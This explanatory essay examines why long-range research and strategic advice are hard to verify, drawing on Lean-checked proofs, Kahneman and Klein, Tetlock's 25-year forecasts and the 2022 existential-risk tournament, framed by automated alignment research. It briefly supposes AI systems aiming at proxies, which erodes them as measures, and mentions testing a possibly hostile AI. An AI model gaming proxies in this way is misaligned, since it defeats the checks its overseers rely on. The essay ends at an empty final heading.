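# Why long-horizon research and strategic advice resist verification

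## What it takes to check a judgment

Research and strategic advice often involve judgments whose results are years away, such as which line of research deserves funding, which market a company should enter, or whether a country should build up its navy. Verifying such a judgment means finding out whether it is correct, either by inspecting it or by observing what follows from it. Some judgments can be verified at once, as when a programmer runs a piece of code to see whether it works. But the outcome of research or strategic advice may come after the adviser has retired, be open to several interpretations, or never come at all. Psychologists and management researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and it now concerns AI developers too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading proposal for making very advanced AI safe,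 in which AI agents would do a growing share of the safety research, including parts that people find hard to check.

### Computer-checked proof

Mathematics offers the cleanest case of verification. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. No human could read it all, but nobody has to, because a small section of Lean's code, the kernel, checks it from basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in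 another. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof one day after its release, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checking programs took about 28 minutes and about three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

A checker of this kind establishes that the steps lead from the assumptions to the theorem as written. It would also pass a misstated theorem or a proof that assumed its own conclusion. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers checked for both faults and confirmed that the statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof uses no additional unproven assumptions. A person still has to inspect a short definition and a few standard axioms.

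The Lean check established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but no such procedure can establish whether a line of research is worth ten years of a mathematician's time. It will also take longer to learn which of the proof's methods will matter elsewhere. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, requires at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it will consider paying.

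Maynard had already signed a declaration on this point in September, days after OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had solved another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Tao (2026) published the text, which carries the names of 25 Fields medallists, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which comes through years of talks, simplification and teaching, and that a rush of true-or-false verdicts could damage this process. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed, and that a community of mathematicians may come to interpret an AI's proof as others have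 interpreted very long human ones. Both sides accept that the proofs are valid, but they disagree about what the proofs are worth and what will come of them, which a proof checker can't settle.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill fifty blank cells in a sudoku, counting those that break the rules. A good solver discards nearly all of these early but still has to search, whereas checking a finished grid only means reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Factorisation is similar. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-four attempts, ending at 89, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that with two primes of a thousand digits each, the check still takes a split second but the search is practically impossible.

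*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains the reason in general terms. Anyone who can test an answer can also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the extra work in producing an answer is the search. Computer scientists call problems whose answers are easy to check NP and problems whose answers are easy to find P. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that some method could always avoid the search.

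Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one, even if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists expect. NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a proof that P and NP differ would tell us nothing about other problems. For instance, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more everyday reason: when a question has many correct answers, a producer needs only one of them, but a checker must be able to tell right from wrong even in borderline cases. A checker could refuse any answer that is hard to assess and ask for a plainer one. That is good advice for computer programs, but it is harder to see what the plainer version of a twenty-year research bet would be.

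Measurements on AI systems mostly find the expected gap between solving and checking, on tasks where the right answer is available for comparison. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls (searches and similar operations) to find a candidate answer to a hard web-research question, and 18 to check one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judge their own steps, with human annotators as the standard. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates their checking ability, because a model that approved every step would judge exactly as many correctly as it had written correctly. A model that beats this baseline has caught more real errors than it has raised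 false alarms, which is useful but still some way short of reliable checking.

The gap in effort between producing an answer and checking it depends on the test. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. His counterexample is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Code, too, can be quick to write and very slow to clear of vulnerabilities. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance, as when a teacher prepares an answer key. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* describes a more laborious example, in which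 Claude spent 11 days turning a 129-page human proof into 13 million lines that a computer can check.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law" that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train an AI system on it. If that is roughly right, AI systems will be strongest on tasks that can be checked well, and their results on those tasks will be a poor guide to their ability on others. *benchmarking real work* similarly argues that benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to grade and so tend to overstate what models can do, but it offers only anecdotes for its claim that models do worse under human grading.

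### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as when they decide what a research paper implies. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and much work that looks crisp has fuzzy parts. For example, a researcher who writes code for an experiment also chooses what to measure, which results to plot and which oddities to investigate.

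A judgment can be easy to check even when its criteria are hard to define. It is difficult to put into words what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether there is a bus in it. Checking is harder in the cases Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgment of the answer is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled. The consensus of qualified people was wrong for decades, until an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905 corrected it. A panel of physicists asked in 1880 to rate a proposal for further work on the aether could have strongly endorsed it, and their agreement would not have been a useful check.

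A task can also have clear criteria but take years to check. In 2046, nearly everyone will agree on whether a certain state still exists, but that evidence isn't available today. Advice about research or strategy commonly lacks both clear criteria and timely evidence. An adviser can wait ten years for the results and then find that experts disagree about whether the plan worked.

### When experience makes a judge worth trusting

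If nobody can check a judgment directly, the next option is to check whether the person who made it tends to be right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions fast. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

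Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues a person could notice have a stable relation to later events, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those relations through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers who interviewed them identified the cues, several of them new to the medical literature, and confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class. An environment can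 still be regular enough when chance plays a large part, as in poker, where good players learn to identify favourable bets.

Confidence cannot replace either condition. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but his feeling of insight persisted. Skill at one task also does not carry over to related tasks. Financial and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while the feedback on their long-term ones is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A good record of quarterly forecasts can therefore give analysts and their clients unearned confidence in forecasts for the next decade.

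People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

Statistical formulas can help where regularities are weak, mainly because they apply the same cue in the same way every time. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and lost in 8. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of success and a set of similar cases, and a government choosing a grand strategy is unlikely to have either.

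The two conditions apply to intuition, but a strategist can also write out an argument for others to inspect. They may catch a false figure or a contradiction. The argument will usually still depend on a few premises about how competitors, voters or nature will behave, and confidence in those premises again has to come from experience or from waiting to see whether they hold.

### Obstacles to feedback

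Feedback is information about how a judgment turned out that someone can use to correct later judgments. Several things can prevent it or make it worthless, most obviously *delay*. An adviser learns nothing from a case until its outcome is known, and by then the adviser's methods or the world may have changed so much that the outcome has little bearing on the next decision.

Judgment is also hard to check when similar decisions are rare. A chess player can learn from thousands of games, but a chief executive may decide on three large mergers in a career. Even if the results came quickly and were unambiguous, three mergers would provide little evidence about the executive's judgment.

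*Noise* is everything besides the quality of a decision that affects its outcome, such as an earthquake that ruins a sound plan or a rival's bankruptcy that lets a poor one succeed. Kahneman and Klein remark that business books celebrate leaders who trusted their gut, and that many of those leaders owed their success more to luck than to genius.

Another difficulty is the *missing comparison*, since nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The typhoid physician could have found his mistake by not touching half of the patients he suspected of having typhoid, but a company that enters a market can't see how it would have done had it stayed out.

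When people can't measure the real outcome, they use a *proxy*, something they can measure now that stands in for it, such as citations for the value of research. Proxies become less reliable measures of the goal, especially once people or AI systems begin to aim at them. The Fields medallists fear this is happening to solved problems, which used to be a sure sign of new insight, now that AI systems can produce the solutions directly.

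Finally, some tests are *too dangerous to run*, such as releasing a possibly hostile AI system to find out whether it is hostile.

### How long a track record has to be

People are bad at guessing how much evidence they need. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose the wrong sample sizes for realistic experiments when they relied on intuition. The resulting advice was to calculate sample sizes instead.

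How many yes-or-no questions would an adviser who is right 60% of the time have to answer before we could distinguish them from a guesser, who is right 50% of the time? By convention, the test should wrongly classify a guesser as better or worse than chance only 5% of the time (a two-sided 5% test), and it should detect the 60% adviser 80% of the time (80% power).

Over *n* independent answers, a guesser's share of correct ones varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The better adviser's share varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√*n*, or about 0.49/√*n*. The first convention puts the pass mark 1.96 standard deviations above 0.5. The second requires that the same mark lie 0.84 standard deviations below 0.6. Both hold when the two distances together fill the gap of 0.1:

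1.96 × 0.5/√*n* + 0.84 × 0.49/√*n* = 0.1

√*n* = (0.98 + 0.41)/0.1 ≈ 13.9

*n* ≈ 194

The pass mark is 111 correct judgments out of 194. A weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day and learns the result the next morning would have 194 results in about 28 weeks. An adviser who makes two strategic judgments a year would need 97 years to make that many, and if each takes five years to resolve, the last result would arrive after about 102 years.

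Over a twenty-year career the same adviser makes forty judgments, thirty of which resolve in time. The pass mark on thirty answers is 21, and an adviser who is truly right 60% of the time has only about an 18% chance of reaching it. About 18% of guessers will get at least 18 of the thirty right, which is a 60% record, so a client who hires on that record cannot tell whether the adviser has skill or is guessing.

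The figure of 194 depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. Checking an adviser who is right 70% of the time takes about 47 judgments, or 28 to 29 years at the same pace, while checking one who is right 55% of the time takes about 783 judgments and nearly four centuries. Comparing an adviser who is right 60% of the time with one who is right 50% of the time takes about 388 judgments from each, because both records are uncertain.

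All of this assumes that judgments are independent, and an adviser's seldom are. Ten recommendations that all assume interest rates will stay low tend to succeed or fail together. If judgments come in batches of ten and the outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 718. A researcher who wants an answer within a working lifetime has to collect judgments from many people on many questions at once. The researcher will then learn about the group much sooner than about any one member.

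## Political forecasts that took 25 years to score

Researchers could score forecasts that other people made decades ago instead of waiting decades for new ones to come due. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists the reasons he learned little from the old forecasts.

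Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected wide access to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Even a precise forecast could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources researchers found for the true number disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

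Few of the old forecasters gave a probability, and words such as "probable" are a poor substitute. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked 23 NATO analysts to turn such words into numbers. According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, "probable" could mean a 30% chance to one of them and an 80% chance to another. The forecasts also usually lacked a baseline for comparison. Anyone can correctly predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years, so being right about that doesn't show skill. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study that aimed to score at least 400 old forecasts, but the scorers treated each one as a guess about the year in which something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

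Forecasting websites now publish precise questions and record probabilities, but most of their long-range questions are still open. In a sample from one such site, Metaculus, half of the forecasts were for outcomes no more than about 118 days away. The sample left out most of the site's long-term forecasts because their outcomes were not yet known, according to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026).

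### Forecasters and questions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock held his first forecasting tournament in 1984. Most of his early questions covered the next one to five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked some participants about the next 25 years. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

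Thirteen participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes. All the probabilities were cumulative, so the ten-year figure could not be lower than the five-year figure. Participants used a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and spent about a minute on each country.

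Four of the 1988 group counted as proliferation experts because they said a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, people counted as experts if they had written articles or other analysis on the topic. Eleven qualified for proliferation and nine for borders. Highly educated generalists made up the comparison group.

The researchers wanted questions that were difficult but possible to answer. They asked about borders and nuclear status, which change slowly and for known reasons, so a forecaster has some chance of seeing a change coming, whereas nobody can predict who will be the American president in 25 years. They also kept to countries where change was plausible, such as those with a past or current weapons programme, because it takes no expertise to predict that Iceland won't build nuclear weapons.

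### The Brier score

The researchers measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score. For a single forecast it is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Suppose that in 1997 someone gave North Korea a 0.7 chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Without a test, it would have been 0.7² = 0.49. Kent's finding matters because the score depends on which probability an analyst meant by "probable". If the event happens, the analyst who meant 80% scores 0.04 and the one who meant 30% scores 0.49.

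Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If they believe the chance is *p* but report *f*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

When events are rare, a forecaster can get a low score by always predicting that they won't happen. Only 12% of the 25-year proliferation questions resolved yes, so someone who gave a probability of zero every time would have scored 0.12. A forecaster has to score below that to show any skill.

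### Better on bombs, no better on borders

Tetlock and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Topic | Years ahead | Always answering zero | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

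Over all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, almost entirely because experts were better at telling likely proliferators from unlikely ones. Both groups were well calibrated, meaning that events they rated at, for example, 30% happened about 30% of the time. But in the 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

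On questions about borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups showed some skill, since they did better than someone who always answered zero, but specialist knowledge did not detectably improve their forecasts.

Error grew about 2.5 times faster on border questions than on the others, by 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Part of this growth occurred because more borders change in 25 years than in five. The score for always answering zero also got worse, from 0.10 to 0.23.

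*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2023 reply to three commentators, takes up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion for why expertise helped with forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Treisman expects expertise to help most where causes are regular, but not so regular that outsiders can see them too. A nuclear weapon requires certain materials and skills and a government that wants one, while borders change for many different local reasons. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Kahneman and Klein had listed long-range political forecasting among the tasks where experience doesn't build reliable intuition, but proliferation looks like at least a partial exception.

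### Adding up risk over time

A forecast for a long period should be consistent with the same person's forecast for a short one. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of getting through *T* periods without it is (1 − *f*)^*T*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which compounds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, over a century. Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, and someone who focused on the yearly figure might still say 1%.

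The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, which compounds to 40% over a century, the same figure they gave for the century. Non-experts gave 13% for ten years, which compounds to 75%, but they gave only 42% for the century. The comparison is rough because an average of several people's forecasts doesn't compound quite as one person's does.

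Anyone can check a forecaster's consistency on the day the forecast is made. If consistent forecasters also proved accurate, a client could use consistency as a proxy for accuracy and skip some of the waiting. Tetlock and colleagues tested consistency on 2,172 sets of three forecasts by calculating which 10- and 25-year figures followed from each 5-year figure. On average, the actual forecasts differed by 0.08 from the compounding formula and by 0.10 from simple addition. Most people who started at 0.1 or higher raised their later estimates too little. Proliferation experts came closest to the formula in these cases, and the researchers see a link between consistency and accuracy. But across all the forecasts, the experts in each field were not significantly more consistent than the non-experts.

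The answer scale weakens this test further. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years, 9.6% over ten and 22.2% over 25. On the 11-point scale, a careful forecaster would enter 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The formula, starting from the rounded zero, would give 0 for all three periods, so the forecaster would be scored as inconsistent. This could have happened often, since 65% of the judgments in the study were zeros.

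### What the wait produced

The participants made about 6,500 judgments on only 82 questions, each asked for three time spans. Five of the 42 proliferation questions had a positive outcome within 25 years. Those five covered only three countries, because the 1988 and 1997 groups both judged Pakistan and North Korea, while only the 1988 group judged India. Pakistan tested in response to India's tests that same year. The evidence that experts could spot a future nuclear power therefore rests on roughly two episodes, one in South Asia and one in North Korea. No country on the list joined the nuclear powers after 2006, so the last 16 years of waiting only confirmed that the others had stayed out.

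The experts' advantage was 0.40 standard deviations, and a statistical test put the chance of so large a gap arising by luck at less than one in a thousand. But the test treated 126 combinations of country and time span as separate pieces of evidence. They overlap heavily, because a country that has no bomb after 25 years had none after five or ten either. The advantage may well be real, but it is less certain than that probability suggests.

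Some outcomes were open to dispute even after 25 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until its 1998 tests, so it was debatable whether India was already a nuclear power when the first group made its forecasts. Counting it as one from the start would have left the five-year scores unchanged to two decimal places. The researchers also coded the border between China and India as unchanged. Reversing that one decision worsened both groups' 25-year scores from about 0.15 to 0.17, a bigger shift than the overall gap between border experts and non-experts.

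The scores also depend on how history turned out. On average, experts had given Iran a 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and non-experts 46%. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired them, the experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. It would have fallen to 0.36 if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran. The experts' advantage on proliferation therefore holds under some other outcomes, but their advantage on nuclear war does not. They scored better on nuclear war because they thought it less likely and none came. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse than non-experts, 0.85 to 0.73.

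The 50- and 100-year forecasts of nuclear war come due in 2047 and 2097. The two groups gave almost the same answers for those dates, so the experts' better record can't help us decide whose forecasts to believe.

### Sceptics and moderates

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought. Radical sceptics think political forecasts soon become worthless the further ahead they look, because disturbances too small to measure can change the course of history. If a few people still forecast well over 25 years, sceptics attribute it to luck. Meliorists, the more moderate school, reply that some situations have forces that push them back towards stability, so accuracy should fade at different speeds on different topics. Tetlock had once sounded closer to the sceptics. In a 2015 book quoted by Open Philanthropy, he and Dan Gardner found no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics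 ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious.

The proliferation result counts against the claim that long-range forecasting skill never exists. The researchers concede a sceptic's likely objection, that they picked slow-moving topics in a fairly calm period. They don't accept that the experts merely got the easy countries right, because the experts kept their advantage when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear. That check proves little by itself, since on a list of countries that all got the bomb, whoever gave the highest probabilities scores best. It is more persuasive when combined with the experts' lower rate of false alarms.

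The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb also objects that a yes-or-no probability is often the wrong thing to forecast. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Probability Conflation* that a war can kill two hundred people or a million, and the probability of "a war" doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose *P* is the chance that losses exceed some threshold *K*. The expected loss from such events is *K* × *P* plus a second term for the amount by which losses may exceed *K*. In many disasters the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to *x*^−*α*, and if *α* is above 1 the second term equals *K* × *P*/(*α* − 1). The total is 1.5 × *K* × *P* when *α* = 3 and 3 × *K* × *P* when *α* = 1.5, so two risks with the same yes-or-no probability can differ twofold in expected loss. Taleb and colleagues put *α* for wars and pandemics below 1, where the expected loss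 is not finite.

This is a strong objection to scoring forecasts of "war", but it matters less for proliferation, where a government either has tested a bomb and declared itself a nuclear power or has not. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, had already answered an earlier version. They argue that governments have to rank threats because they can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, and that any ranking depends on judgments of probability, even unstated ones, so those judgments should be as accurate as possible. They concede that methods for improving forecasts will probably help less as events become rarer. Taleb and colleagues ask in return whether a government would act differently if forecasters raised the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

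The political scientist Paul Poast doubts that a good forecast can be scored fairly with a plain yes or no. In 1990 John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, and the major powers of western and central Europe have not fought each other since. But his forecast assumed that NATO would dissolve, and instead it grew. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast thinks this makes the forecast look quite accurate. A safer conclusion is that the forecast was never tested. Strategic advice is often conditional in the same way, and when the condition isn't met, the advice can't be verified no matter how long one waits.

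Each camp can explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want them to place bets before the next study. They imagine sceptics betting that the average advantage of experts beyond five years is zero, give or take 0.1, and moderates betting on 0.20, give or take 0.15. If each bet describes a bell curve, an observed advantage of exactly 0.40 is about 800 times more likely under the moderates' bet. The researchers wrote both bets after they knew the result, so this can't count as a win for the moderates. Still, clear bets made in advance could settle the argument quickly once the forecasts come due. The researchers have in mind a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049.

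Language models might let researchers score long-range forecasts without the wait. A model with no information from after a certain date could forecast events that have already happened, and researchers could score its forecasts at once. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 resolved questions and found that telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on texts written no later than 1913. They measured how improbable later events were according to the model, which is not yet a test of its forecasts. Even a good result would be evidence about the model, not about human experts. Later information is also hard to keep out. Another group's model, supposedly limited to texts from before 1931, could name the American president of 1936.

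## The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity by 2100

Researchers can check old forecasts about first nuclear weapons tests because enough countries have carried one out, but they have no such record for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, nevertheless held a tournament in 2022 on how likely humanity is to die out, or come close to it, by 2100. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that after the COVID-19 pandemic began, he and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks and couldn't find one. He says many people were quoting a single table of the philosopher Toby Ord's own estimates, from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

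### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts of things such as elections and the price of gold. The others were experts who had published or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from nuisance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. Each participant estimated the chance of both by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, including some on AI progress over the next few years.

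Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words.

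The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the short-run questions. They used a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, gives people no reason to misstate their beliefs. They also paid cash prizes for persuasion to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer.

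### An argument that changed few minds

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these final medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

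The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war.

In their first, private forecasts, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.5% and experts put it at 6%. The gap later shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Which comparison matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who multiplies the risk by the harm of extinction will get answers that differ by a factor of eight, while a government that only wants the risk below 5% could accept either figure. The superforecasters moved away from the experts,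 and Karger is not sure that the debate caused even the experts' shift, since news about AI safety during those months could have reassured them.

Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the attempts at persuasion over too many questions, 59 in all, and should have devoted the time to a few central disagreements. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback from others usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then there were only written notes to go by.

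*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when the result is less likely to embarrass them. The paper notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the gap between long-run and short-run forecasts also fits a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late and fast, since, as Karger says in the interview, an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start.

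The probabilities may be less reliable than they look. Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public, who at first gave a median probability of 2% for extinction by AI, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The team then showed the same people eight to ten rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold change from a change of format, compared with an eightfold disagreement between superforecasters and experts. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Superforecasters and experts have more practice with small probabilities, but at the time of the interview the institute had not tried the same test on them.

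### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

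Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
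| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress, in a field that happened to progress rapidly.

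Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or that the current trend continues. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. A forecaster could score well on such questions by extrapolating well, but human extinction has no past trend to extrapolate.

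The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help them decide whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Why surviving to 2100 would settle very little

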